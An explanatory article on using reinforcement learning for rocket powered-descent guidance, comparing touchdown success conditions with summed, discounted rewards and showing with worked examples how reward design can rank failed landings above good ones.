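# Success at the moment of touchdown and reward summed over an episode

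## Landing as a reinforcement learning problem

Powered descent is the last phase of a rocket landing, when the vehicle brakes with its engines until it reaches the ground. On Mars it lasts about a minute, during which onboard guidance software sets how hard each engine burns. Since the Apollo programme, engineers have mostly derived these commands from equations of motion and a required final state, but in recent years some have used reinforcement learning instead. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward actions that lead to a higher total reward.

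Whether a landing succeeds depends on the vehicle's position, speed, tilt and rotation rate at touchdown, when it first contacts the surface. Reinforcement learning ranks behaviour by the total reward collected over the whole descent. Explaining how much these two measures can differ requires the basic vocabulary of both landing and reinforcement learning.

### One descent, step by step

Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing*, trained a guidance program for a simulated Mars lander. To their knowledge, it was the first published work to do so for a planetary lander with six degrees of freedom, meaning one that both moves and rotates freely in three dimensions. Their lander has a mass of 2,000 kg and four engines, each with a thrust between 1,000 and 5,000 newtons. It starts 2,300 to 2,400 m above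 the ground, descending at 70 to 90 m/s. If it started at 2,400 m, descending vertically at 80 m/s, and braked evenly to a stop at the surface, it would land after 60 seconds.

The *state* is the set of numbers giving the lander's position, velocity, attitude (its orientation in space), rate of rotation and remaining mass at one moment. Time advances in *steps*. In the simulation of Gaudet and colleagues, each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so the 60-second descent takes 300 steps. At each step the program chooses an *action*, here one thrust level for each engine, and the simulator computes the next state.

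A *policy* is the rule that turns the current situation into an action, here a small neural network. Its input, called the observation, need not include the complete state. Gaudet and colleagues supplied altitude, attitude, rotation, an estimate of the time to go and the deviation from a target velocity, but no horizontal coordinates. During training, the policy outputs a probability distribution over thrust levels and the program samples from it, because it can only learn about actions it sometimes tries. In flight, the engineers would turn this randomness off.

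An *episode* is one run from the starting state to termination. For this lander, an episode ends when the vehicle tips past a set angle or its altitude falls below zero, so hitting the ground at 60 m/s ends an episode just as a gentle landing does.

After each step the simulator returns one number, the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted: each reward is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With steps numbered from 0 to T, the return is

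$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k r_k .$$

Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, treat every episode as ending in an absorbing state, which the system never leaves and which always yields a reward of zero. Returns can therefore be compared across episodes of different lengths.

Suppose the descent had only five steps. The reward is −1 on each of the first four, for fuel, and +10 on the last, for a good landing. With γ = 0.9 the return is 3.122:

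| Step | Reward | Weight | Weighted reward | Return from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3.122 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 4.58 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 | 6.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.729 | −0.729 | 8 |
| 4 | +10 | 0.6561 | 6.561 | 10 |

Without discounting, the sum would be 6. Each entry in the last column is the reward for its step plus 0.9 times the entry below it, so the column is filled in from the bottom up.

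That column leads to the *value function*, which gives the expected return from each state if the policy flies the rest of the descent. The return is an expectation because wind, sensor noise and the policy's own randomness make the outcome uncertain. If the lander touches down well eight times in ten from the state at step 4, and a bad touchdown earns 0, the value of that state is 8 instead of 10, and the value at the start drops from 3.122 to about 1.81. Control engineers know nearly the same quantity, with the sign reversed, as the cost-to-go.

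Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Gaudet and colleagues drew a new starting state for every episode and varied the lander's mass by up to 5 percent and gravity by about 2 percent, so the expected return is an average over all these conditions. After every 120 episodes, their algorithm adjusted the network. An action became more probable in similar situations if the return after it had been higher than the value function predicted, and less probable if the return had been lower. The quality of a landing affects this update only through the rewards.

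The designer's choice of reward therefore determines what the program learns to do. In one textbook task from Sutton and Barto, a controller has to keep a system from failing, and the return is highest if it puts off failure for as long as possible. In another, a vehicle has to get to the top of a hill, and the return is highest if it arrives in the fewest steps. Although the learning method can be the same in both tasks, the first reward favours long episodes and the second short ones.

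### Running costs and final costs

Optimal control, the older mathematical theory behind most landing guidance, looks for the control input over time that makes a cost as small as possible. In his textbook on the subject Liberzon (2011) writes the general cost as

$$J(u) = \int_{t_0}^{t_f} L\big(t, x(t), u(t)\big)\,dt + K(t_f, x_f),$$

where x is the state, u the control and $x_f$ the state at the final time $t_f$. The running cost L accumulates along the way. The terminal cost K depends only on when and where the trajectory ends. A problem with both parts has the *Bolza* form. If there is no terminal cost it has the *Lagrange* form, and if there is no running cost, the *Mayer* form. For the lander, total fuel is a Lagrange objective, the distance from the target at touchdown is a Mayer objective, and fuel plus some multiple of that distance is a Bolza objective.

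These forms are less different than they look, because one can rewrite each as another. To turn a running cost into a terminal one, Liberzon adds a state variable that works like a meter: it starts at zero, grows at the rate L, and its final reading is the accumulated cost. A rocket already carries such a meter in its mass. The lander loses mass in proportion to thrust, so that

$$m(0) - m(t_f) = \frac{1}{I_{sp}\,g_{ref}} \int_0^{t_f} \lVert \mathbf{T}(t) \rVert \, dt ,$$

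where **T** is the thrust and $I_{sp}$ the specific impulse, a measure of engine efficiency. With the values of Gaudet and colleagues (225 s and 9.8 m/s²), a steady 10,000 newtons for 60 seconds burns about 272 kg. The least total thrust and the greatest final mass are thus the same aim, once in Lagrange and once in Mayer form. Dragan and Botez tried both in simulated landings of a rocket's first stage and found that the choice affected fuel efficiency and the trajectory. The algebra equates the exact problems, but their solver works through a series of approximations, which may well be where the difference arises.

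A terminal cost can also be converted into a running cost, because it equals its value at the start plus the sum of its changes during the flight.

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) call reinforcement learning's discounted sum a Lagrange-type objective, and they regard such sums as unsuited to requirements about what must happen, or never happen, during a run. The label correctly describes rewards being added up over the run, but the final state can still count. In a chess example from McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), the reward comes only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Every other term in the sum is zero, so apart from discounting, the objective is a Mayer objective. A landing reward can also come only at touchdown, or it can combine a touchdown reward with rewards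 along the way, as in the five-step example. The sum can therefore include touchdown, but it has no way to require that the trajectory meet a condition.

### From boundary conditions to terms in a reward

Classical guidance uses boundary conditions to fix the state at the beginning or end of the trajectory, and excludes any trajectory that violates them. Landing guidance used these conditions before it used cost functions. Frenkel and Shaferman (2026) recount in *Optimal Powered Descent Guidance with Pyramid-Shaped Approach-Angle Constraints* that the Apollo law assumed thrust acceleration was a quadratic function of time and computed its coefficients from the required final position, velocity and acceleration. Its designers did not derive the law by minimising a cost function.

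Later work kept the conditions at touchdown and added a quantity to minimise over the descent. Acikmese and Ploen (2007), in *Convex Programming Approach to Powered Descent Guidance for Mars Landing*, sought the descent that uses the least fuel and put the problem in a form that a computer can solve reliably. Current research still combines a total to minimise with conditions on the final state. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Microsecond-Class Powered-Descent Optimization via Exact Condensation and Strong Convex Regularization*, divide a 60-second Mars descent into 30 points in time, sum the thrust acceleration over them (with a small extra term that makes the solution unique) and require zero position and zero velocity at the end. Frenkel and Shaferman integrate the square of the thrust acceleration and also set the whole final state to zero.

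In all of these problems, the cost ranks only trajectories that land as required, so saving fuel cannot compensate for a hard impact. Liberzon's general formulation has the same effect. The clock stops when the trajectory first enters a target set, and a trajectory that never enters it has an infinite or undefined cost. If the target set contains only states at rest at the landing site, a crash never enters it. By contrast, the reinforcement learning episode ends at the ground whatever the speed, and a crash receives a finite return like any other descent.

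Gaudet and colleagues state the landing problem twice, first as the standard minimum-fuel problem for a lander treated as a point, and then in the form they gave to the learning algorithm.

| | Minimum-fuel problem | Reinforcement learning problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | The only quantity to minimise | One of five quantities to minimise |
| Final position | Must equal the target | Minimise the error at the final time |
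| Final velocity | Must equal the target | Minimise the error at the final time |
| Final attitude and rotation | Absent, since a point has neither | Minimise pitch and roll, and minimise the rate of rotation |
| Approach path | Inside a cone above the site throughout | Over the last 2 m, downward speed more than five times horizontal speed; rewarded but not enforced |
| Attitude in flight | Absent | Pitch and roll below 80 degrees; a violation ends the episode with a negative reward |
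| Starting state | One given state | Drawn at random from a range |
| Equations of motion | Constraints | Built into the simulator |

The conditions on final position and velocity have moved from the constraints into the list of things to minimise, where they stand beside fuel. The reason, in the authors' words, is that the learner responds to "a single cost (reward) signal". But the five quantities come in metres, metres per second, radians, radians per second and newtons. Somebody has to choose weights that turn them into one number, and each pair of weights is an exchange rate: so much extra speed at touchdown for so much fuel. (The reward they eventually built also includes a bonus for landing within set limits.)

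Trading of this kind is older than reinforcement learning. Frenkel and Shaferman mention an earlier guidance law with "soft" final conditions, in which a matrix of weights penalises the final error, a Bolza objective. A reduced version of the example shows what softening does. Leave out gravity and position, and consider only the speed v, which starts at $v_0$ and which the engines change with acceleration u over a fixed time $t_f$. Minimise

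$$\tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t_f} u^2\,dt + \tfrac{1}{2}\,w\,v(t_f)^2 .$$

The best control is a constant braking acceleration $u = -w\,v(t_f)$, and the speed left at the end is

$$v(t_f) = \frac{v_0}{1 + w\,t_f} .$$

With $v_0$ = 80 m/s and $t_f$ = 60 s, a weight of 0.1 leaves a final speed of 11.4 m/s, a weight of 1 leaves 1.3 m/s, and a weight of 10 leaves 0.13 m/s. The final speed reaches zero only in the limit of infinite weight, which is equivalent to imposing the boundary condition. A weight that is large enough for one descent may also be too small for another. If the lander must touch down at no more than 2 m/s, a weight of 0.65 is just enough from 80 m/s. From 90 m/s the same weight leaves 2.25 m/s, so the optimal solution of the problem as posed is a failed landing. A boundary condition needs no such adjustment, but a policy trained on a range of starting states must use one set of weights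 for all of them.

If reaching the target is imposed as a boundary condition and no trajectory can reach it from the current state, the minimum-fuel problem has no solution and the guidance system has no trajectory to follow. *Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization* (Blackmore, Açikmeşe and Scharf) handles this case by minimizing landing error instead, which is a cost on the final state. A trained policy returns a thrust command from any state, but the command is not guaranteed to be a good one.

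Gaudet and colleagues had other reasons for translating success at touchdown into a summed reward. Optimal control usually yields a single trajectory from a single starting state, and a separate controller then has to follow it. The trained policy covers the whole range of starting states, commands the engines directly and can learn in any simulator, however complicated its physics. It also takes less than a millisecond to compute each command. This speed has since become less of an advantage, at least for simple models. Li and colleagues solve their problem in 68 microseconds on average on an ordinary Intel processor, for a point of constant mass with no restrictions on its path. The other advantages are still considerable, and they explain why engineers accept the need for a reward.

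The learning problem does not require a good touchdown. If the reward gives enough weight to other things, the policy with the highest expected return can land outside the limits more often than a policy with a lower return. This raises the question of which rewards make the policy with the highest expected return also the one that most often lands within the limits.

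## Stating the touchdown condition exactly

Judging whether a reward favours good landings requires a definition of "a good landing" that a program can check. The check takes one state and returns yes or no. To write it, an engineer must decide which event counts as contact, which recorded state represents that event, which quantities have limits and how to combine those limits. Published studies make these choices differently, and some of the differences can change whether a landing counts as successful.

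### The moment of contact

The simplest event to detect in a simulator is the altitude reaching zero, as in the Mars simulation of Gaudet and colleagues. In *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) count every state at height zero as a landing, good or bad. They used a detailed rocket model from LandSpace, a Chinese launch company.

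Because a simulation moves in steps, it almost never produces a state at exactly zero height, so the software has to check whether the height crossed zero between steps. *Impact-Aware Online Motion Planning for Fully-Actuated Bipedal Robot Walking* (2019) also includes direction in the condition, so a robot's foot lands when its height is zero and it is moving down. Without the direction, a take-off would count too. If the surface moves, height and velocity have to be relative to it, since a ship's deck, for example, can rise to meet a hovering vehicle.

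Altitude also needs a reference point on the vehicle. If that point is high on the body, the engineer subtracts a fixed distance to the feet, which is correct only when the vehicle is upright. On a rocket whose feet are 5 m from its axis, a tilt of 3° lowers one foot by about 26 cm. If the rocket is descending at 1 m/s, that foot touches the ground about a quarter of a second before the corrected altitude reaches zero.

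A contact-force threshold avoids this geometry and also works on uneven ground. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck*, Shankar, Prachand and colleagues (2026) register first contact in simulation when the force on the body exceeds 2 newtons, about 6 percent of the weight of the quadcopter they flew. But a force appears only once the collision has begun. The designer must also choose which contact counts. *Reactive Landing Controller for Quadruped Robots* (2023) estimates the force on each foot from the motor torques and places touchdown at the first instant when all feet are on the ground. For a rocket with feet 10 m apart and a tilt of 3°, the last foot is still 52 cm up when the first one lands. By the time the last foot lands, the first impact has already changed the vehicle's speed and rotation, so limits on those quantities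 should apply at first contact.

Motor disarm, when the autopilot switches the motors off, is easy to log on a real aircraft but a poor substitute for contact. An ordinary autopilot disarms only after the airframe stops moving, which never happens on a heaving deck. Shankar and colleagues therefore had their policy cut the thrust within 7 cm of the deck. In 31 landings under motion capture, the average closing speed was 0.29 m/s at the cutoff and 0.53 m/s at first contact, about 0.2 seconds later. The average landing met their 0.5 m/s limit at the cutoff but exceeded it at contact. They judge the policy at the cutoff because it has no control afterwards. This is a fair test of the policy, but the airframe still has to absorb the higher speed.

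### Which state to read

A simulator stores the state at intervals, and contact nearly always falls between two stored states. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the LandSpace rocket can brake at about 8 m/s² on the single engine it uses at the end of the descent. The Mars lander of Gaudet and colleagues can brake almost as hard late in its descent. At 8 m/s², speed changes by 1.6 m/s over one of the Mars lander's 0.2-second steps. The LandSpace limit on descent speed is 1 m/s, so reading the wrong sample can cause an error larger than the tolerance.

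Suppose that at the last sample above the surface, the lander is 0.15 m up and descending at 1.9 m/s. It keeps braking at 8 m/s², and the simulator lets it pass through the ground until the next sample.

| State used for the test | Time (s) | Height (m) | Descent speed (m/s) | Result at a 1 m/s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last sample above the surface | 0 | 0.15 | 1.9 | Fail |
| True contact | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | Fail |
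| First sample below the surface | 0.2 | −0.07 | 0.3 | Pass |
| Straight line between the two samples | 0.136 | 0 | 0.81 | Pass |

The sample below the surface turns a failure into a comfortable pass. The sample above it gives the right answer here, but only by luck: with a starting height of 0.12 m and a speed of 1.6 m/s, the lander would touch down at an acceptable 0.8 m/s and the earlier sample would fail it. Even interpolation goes wrong if it assumes that height falls in a straight line, because a braking lander covers more of the distance early in the interval. The correct contact time solves the equation of motion

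$$0.15 - 1.9\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 8\,t^2 = 0 ,$$

which has two roots, 0.1 and 0.375 seconds. The later root belongs to a lander that has sunk through the ground, reversed and come back up. *How to run on rough terrains* (2018) treats a similar problem for a runner in mid-air: it solves for the points where the flight path meets the ground and keeps the root that corresponds to first contact.

Shorter intervals remove most of this problem. Jiang and colleagues give their controller an interval of 10 milliseconds, in which the speed changes by at most 0.08 m/s at that rate of braking. A straight line between samples is then accurate to within 0.001 m/s. An engineer can tell in advance which quantities need care by dividing each one's largest change between samples by its tolerance. At 0.2-second intervals, the ratio is 1.6 for descent speed and 0.04 for horizontal position, if the rocket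 drifts at 1 m/s and the position tolerance is 5 m.

Readers can sometimes infer from published results which sample the software used. In the simulator from *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (Chowdhury and Joshi, 2026), the landing surface is at a height of 13 units, but the average final height over 100,000 episodes is 12.947. The difference of 0.053 units is half the distance the rocket travels in one simulation frame at its average touchdown speed, as would be expected if the simulator checked every frame and kept the first one below the surface. The error is small here because even full braking changes the speed by only 9 percent of the limit per frame. The policy acts once every three frames, and checking at that interval would have allowed a change of 26 percent.

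Interpolation must also stop before the impact. In the usual rigid-body model, positions are continuous through a collision but velocities jump. *A Flexible MATLAB/Simulink Simulator for Robotic Floating-base Systems* (2024) assumes an inelastic collision, after which the point of contact is at rest. A foot that hits the ground at 10 m/s then has zero speed just after impact, and a test that used this value would accept any crash. The rotation rate after impact is also misleading, because an impact on one foot can set a steady vehicle turning. In their simulation benchmark, Shankar and colleagues take the speed one policy step before first contact, so that the collision cannot reduce it. A rocket braking at 8 m/s² would lose 0.4 m/s during their 0.05-second step, so its touchdown speed would still need interpolation.

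### Quantities and tolerances

Jiang and colleagues set ten limits for the LandSpace rocket at height zero:

| Quantity | At the start of the episode | Limit at touchdown |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target, north–south | −450 to 550 m | 5 m either way |
| Distance from the target, east–west | Up to 500 m | 5 m either way |
| Descent speed | 250 to 350 m/s | 0 to 1 m/s |
| Sideways speed, north–south | −60 to 40 m/s | 1 m/s either way |
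| Sideways speed, east–west | Up to 50 m/s | 1 m/s either way |
| Tilt, on each of two axes | Up to 0.5° | 3° either way |
| Rotation rate, on the same two axes | Up to 0.1°/s | 1.5°/s either way |
| Total mass | 49,500 to 50,500 kg | At least 40,000 kg |

"Within 5 m" can mean 5 m in each direction or 5 m in a straight line. These limits apply to each direction separately, so the permitted area is a square, and a rocket that lands 4.5 m north and 4.5 m east of the target passes although it is 6.4 m away. The total sideways speed can likewise reach 1.4 m/s and the total tilt about 4.2°. Gaudet and colleagues instead limit the straight-line distance to 5 m, which makes the area a circle. Both tests are reasonable, but the landing described above would fail the second.

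The table also leaves out a third angle and its rate of change. Gaudet and colleagues similarly set no limit on yaw, the lander's heading, because their vehicle is symmetrical. Any omission needs a reason of this kind. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (Chowdhury and Joshi, 2026) reports that a rocket trained to land in wind succeeded in 96.7 percent of 100,000 episodes, but the success test covered position, vertical speed and horizontal speed, not tilt. One of the successful landings had a tilt of 50.71°. Five percent of the successes had tilts above 10.1°, so a 10° limit would have cut the success rate to at most about 91.8 percent. The paper defines this stricter test but gives no figure for it, and the exact value requires a count of the episodes that meet all four limits.

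Tolerances also differ between studies, so a success rate means little unless the limits are stated with it. Gaudet and colleagues allow a total speed of up to 2 m/s, a tilt of 0.2 radians (11.5°) on each axis and a rotation rate of 0.2 radians per second. Shankar and colleagues used speed limits of 0.25 m/s in simulation and 0.5 m/s in flight.

### Combining the limits

A landing is good only if it meets every limit, so the parts of the condition must be joined with "and". Gaudet and colleagues do this in the formula for their landing bonus, but the published version omits the absolute value when it compares each attitude angle with the limit. Read literally, it would accept a lander leaning 60° in the negative direction. The formula's symbol for the limit stands for both 0.2 radians at touchdown and about 79° in flight, so a programmer who stored one value for both could accept landings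 at almost any tilt. Their code may well avoid both problems.

Yes and no are enough to count successes, but they do not show how close a landing came. Metres and degrees become comparable once each error is divided by its own tolerance. The *normalised error* of quantity i is

$$e_i = \frac{\lvert s_i - s_i^{\text{target}} \rvert}{\text{tolerance}_i} ,$$

so 0 is perfect and 1 is exactly at the limit. The *worst normalised error* is the largest of these values, $E = \max_i e_i$, and the touchdown condition holds when E is at most 1. Jiang and colleagues use this maximum in their reward.

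One-sided limits need a convention for the target and tolerance. For a descent speed between 0 and 1 m/s, a target of 0 with a tolerance of 1 m/s is better than the midpoint, 0.5 m/s, with a tolerance of 0.5 m/s. The midpoint gives the correct pass mark, but the gentlest possible contact would score 1, as if it had barely passed. A target of 0 is safe as long as the contact event already requires downward motion. For the mass limit, the score can be the fuel burned from a nominal 50,000 kg divided by the 10,000 kg allowance.

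If a rocket lands 1 m north of the target with a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s, a tilt of 0.6° and a descent speed of 1.5 m/s, the normalised errors for these four quantities are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5. Considering only these quantities, the mean error is 0.525, which looks like a comfortable pass, but the landing has failed because the maximum error is 1.5.

The mean becomes a worse test as more quantities are added, because small errors in the quantities that are easy to control offset a large error in the one that is hard to control. With three other errors at 0.2, the descent speed could reach 3.4 m/s before the mean exceeded 1, and with nine it could reach 8.2 m/s. Lowering the pass mark does not solve the problem, because the mark would have to be 0.25 to catch any single violation among four quantities. A landing with all four errors at 0.3 would then fail although it is well within every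 limit.

In the wind study by Chowdhury and Joshi, 2,718 of the 3,237 failed touchdowns (84 percent) broke exactly one of the three limits. Most were slow enough in both directions but missed the pad.

With $t_c$ for the time of first contact and $s(t_c^-)$ for the state just before impact, the complete test is

$$\text{success} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if contact occurs and } \max_i e_i\big(s(t_c^-)\big) \le 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

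The second line counts every episode without a touchdown as a failure. This includes episodes in the LandSpace simulation that stop because the rocket runs out of fuel or starts to climb, and 107 episodes in the wind study that ran out of time.

### What the state must contain

The test can use only what is in the state. A fuel limit therefore requires the state to include the remaining mass, which shows how much fuel has been burned. If the surface moves, the state must also include its height and velocity. A requirement such as "pause above the site before descending" depends on history, so the state needs added memory, such as a reward machine.

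The test can also use quantities that the policy doesn't observe. Jiang and colleagues test the mass, but give their policy only twelve values for position, velocity, attitude and rotation, plus the axial load. In the wind study, the policy receives noisy measurements while the touchdown check uses the simulator's true state. This is the right choice for a simulator, because if the check used the noisy values, a sensor error could make a good landing count as a failure or a bad one count as a success.

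The state at first contact also does not determine by itself whether the vehicle stays upright, which depends on the spread of the legs, the slope and friction of the ground, and how quickly the thrust dies away. Separate limits on each quantity also ignore how the errors combine. A rocket that drifts north at 1 m/s while leaning and rotating in the same direction may tip over, whereas one with the same speed and the opposite lean may settle, even though both have the same worst normalised error. The simulations by Gaudet et al. and Jiang et al. end at the surface, so their success rates describe only the arrival.

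Testing for stability means continuing the simulation with a model of the legs and the ground until the vehicle comes to rest, then checking its tilt. This test should be added to the touchdown condition rather than replace it, because simulated legs may be perfectly rigid. A rocket with such legs could hit the ground at 10 m/s, stay upright and pass a test of its final position alone.

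## Why scoring every step can miss the moment that counts

Rewards given at every step usually help the policy learn, but they can also give a failed landing a higher return than a good one. An engineer can check for this before training by writing down two descents, one clearly better than the other, and computing the return of each. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this check to nine published rewards for self-driving cars. It compared a car that drives until it crashes with one that stays idle, and seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return.

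Landing rewards can fail the same check for five different reasons.

### Many steps outweigh one

Suppose the reward at each step is −0.01 for every m/s of error in the lander's speed. *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (Gaudet and Linares, 2019) gives velocity error this weight in a simulated Mars landing. Suppose also that the target speed at contact is zero and the limit is 2 m/s, with no other reward and no discounting.

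| Descent | Error on the first 99 steps (m/s) | Error at contact (m/s) | Return | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −1.02 | Fail |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.49 | Success |

Descent A has the higher return although it hits the ground too fast. Its error is larger by 2.5 m/s at contact but smaller by 0.5 m/s on each of the 99 steps before, which adds up to 49.5. Descent B would rank first only if the contact step had at least about 20 times the weight of any other step. With time steps a quarter as long, the same flight has 396 steps before contact, and that factor rises to about 79. Shortening the time step without rescaling the step rewards can therefore change which landing ranks higher.

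A success bonus also corrects the order if it is larger than 0.47, the gap between the two returns. Gaudet and Linares used a bonus of 10, which would give B a return of 8.51.

The success bonus can be smaller than the sum of the step rewards if it is large compared with how much that sum can differ between a good landing and a bad one. Chowdhury and Joshi give their rocket 0.08 for each unit of horizontal distance it closes, so an approach from 1,250 units away earns about 100, while their success bonus is at most 55. The smaller bonus does little harm because every descent that ends near the pad earns nearly the same 100.

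### A surplus in one quantity covers a deficit in another

Even if a penalty considers only the state at touchdown, summing the normalised errors can penalise a successful landing more than a failed one, just as averaging them can. A failed landing with errors of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5 loses 1.9 points, while a successful one with three errors of 0.8 loses 2.4.

Squaring the errors ranks this pair correctly, with the failed landing losing 2.33 and the successful one 1.92. But a failed landing with errors of 0, 0 and 1.2 would lose 1.44, which is less than the successful one. Any sum of smoothly increasing penalties will misrank some pairs this way, because a landing that is just outside one limit and otherwise perfect loses less than one that is just inside all of them.

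Multiplying the scores does not remove the problem either. Li, Sit and colleagues (2026), in *WaveLander*, trained a policy to choose the vertical speed of a drone landing on a platform that rocks with the waves. At contact the drone receives

$$1000\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\theta^2}{2\cdot 0.10^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\dot h^2}{2\cdot 0.45^2}\right),$$

where θ is the platform's tilt in radians and $\dot h$ the vertical speed in m/s relative to the platform. Their success test allows a difference of at most 0.10 radians (5.7°) between the attitudes of drone and platform. If the drone is level, touching down at 0.45 m/s on a platform tilted by 0.10 radians is a success and earns 368. A perfectly gentle touchdown at 0.12 radians is a failure and earns 487.

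In simulation, the policy met the tilt limit in 30 to 76 percent of landings, depending on the drone and on how far the platform rocked. A drone that simply descended at 0.3 m/s met it in 5 to 33 percent. The policy did better than a steady descent, but we can't tell from these figures whether its misses were caused by the reward or by a platform that was rarely level.

Chowdhury and Joshi reduce the success bonus for tilt. The bonus is 40 points, plus up to 10 for a soft touchdown, plus 5 × (1 − θ/10°), where θ is the tilt, so each degree subtracts half a point. Halving the vertical speed from the limit of 0.2 units per frame to 0.1 adds 5 points, which offsets 10° of tilt. At their average touchdown speed, an upright landing earns about 50 points and the landing at 50.71° earns about 24. A rocket lying flat on its side would still earn about 5, whereas an upright one that came down slowly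 just outside the pad would lose 15.

The reward is consistent with the success test. In the final training stage, the rocket no longer had to be upright and was no longer penalized for tilt at each step, so it could lean to accelerate toward the pad and to brake. An engineer who needs the rocket upright would have to include tilt in the test for the bonus.

### Conditions met at different moments

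A step-by-step score can also reward a descent that meets each condition at some point but never meets them all at once. Suppose the limits are 5 m from the target, a descent speed of 1 m/s and a tilt of 3°, and each second earns one point for each limit met. A descent could then earn points for all three limits without ever meeting them in the same second.

| Time to contact (s) | Distance (m) | Descent speed (m/s) | Tilt (°) | Limit broken | Points |
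|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Distance | 2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Distance | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4.4 | Tilt | 2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 4.4 | Tilt | 2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | Speed | 2 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Speed | 2 |

The lander drifts toward the target at 1.5 m/s, leans back to stop the drift, straightens up and then throttles down too early. Each quantity is within its limit in four of the six rows, so the descent earns 12 points out of 18, but the three are never all within their limits at the same time. Another lander might arrive fast, leaning and off to one side, and bring everything within limits only at contact. It would land successfully but earn only 3 points.

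The remedy is to give reward only on steps where all the conditions hold at once. Chowdhury and Joshi do this in their first training stage, in which the rocket learns to fly to a point above the pad and hover there. It earns 0.3 points on a decision (one action chosen by the policy) only if its distance, height, both speeds and tilt are all within tolerance. The lander in the table would earn nothing under this rule. But the rocket earns points for as long as it stays in the right state, so the rule also affects how long it should fly to maximize its total reward.

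### Rewards per step change the length of the flight

Suppose a successful landing pays 10, a crash costs nothing and the episode ends after 300 steps at the latest. The table gives the return without discounting:

| Reward per step | Land after 100 steps | Hover until step 300 | Crash after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 30 | 60 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −10 | −60 | −4 |

With a positive step reward, hovering has the highest return. With a negative one, it is best to crash early.

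*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) allows only negative or zero step rewards in a simulated landing task. The stated reason is that episodes in this task generally end in success. That assumption is risky early in training, when most episodes end badly. Gaudet and Linares ran into this problem. Nearly all their step rewards were negative, so tipping over early would have raised the return. They therefore added a small constant reward for staying in flight.

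The sign of the step reward affects how trained policies behave. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared positive, negative and neutral step rewards for programs that learn from demonstrations. With positive rewards, the programs failed in every environment and the episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where an episode could end in several ways, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than neutral rewards. Landing is a task of this second kind, because an episode can end in a crash or a good touchdown.

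The size of the step reward matters too. *ProRL* (2026) describes training software to recommend a sequence of items. Because the step rewards were positive on average, the sequences quickly grew to the maximum length of about 10. Subtracting a fixed amount from every step reward helped only when that amount fell within a very narrow range.

*SALSA-RL* (2025) deliberately rewards each step to make a simple simulated lander hover instead of land. The lander normally gains 100 points for landing and loses 100 for crashing. The paper removes the landing bonus, gives 0.2 points per step and deducts 300 for touching the ground. At 0.2 points per step, 500 steps of hovering add up to the original landing bonus.

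A reward can favour endless flight without the policy learning it. In Chowdhury and Joshi's hovering stage, the episode ends with a bonus of 30 once the rocket has held all the tolerances for 15 decisions in a row. With their discount factor of 0.995 and time penalty of 0.025, ending the episode this way is worth about 32 from the moment the rocket first meets the tolerances. A rocket that slipped outside them on every fifteenth decision would never trigger the ending and could collect about 51, minus some small penalties for speed and tilt. During training, episodes ran to the limit of 2,200 decisions for long periods, which Chowdhury and Joshi attribute to early exploration and the difficulty of the task. The average length later fell to between 650 and 850 decisions, so the policy evidently did not settle on the higher-reward behaviour.

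### Discounting shrinks the final reward

With a discount factor of 0.995, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.007. A success bonus of 10 then adds only 0.067 to the return at the start of the descent. If an early manoeuvre saves fuel worth 0.1 but reduces the chance of success from 100% to 50%, the expected loss from the bonus is 0.033, so the manoeuvre raises the return. If the same choice came 200 steps before touchdown, the expected loss would be 1.83, far more than the fuel saved. Discounting therefore distorts early decisions most, including those that determine whether the vehicle arrives with enough height and fuel to correct its errors.

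Chowdhury and Joshi note that their discount factor of 0.995 corresponds to a timescale of about 200 decisions. At 20 decisions per second, this is 10 seconds, while their successful flights last 26 seconds on average. At the start of such a flight, the success bonus is discounted to about 7% of its full value. They rely on the rewards for progress, speed and thrust direction to guide the rocket until the bonus is close enough to matter.

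Even a reward given only for success can favour a less reliable descent, because discounting favours shorter flights. With a discount factor of 0.995 per step, a 900-step descent that succeeds 61 percent of the time has a slightly higher expected return than a 1,000-step descent that always succeeds.

Discounting also makes it worthwhile to postpone a penalty. A crash penalty of 10 is discounted to 6.1 if it comes after 100 steps and to 0.8 if it comes after 500. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend that the reward at the end of an episode never be negative, because a policy trained with such a penalty may prolong the flight to avoid it.

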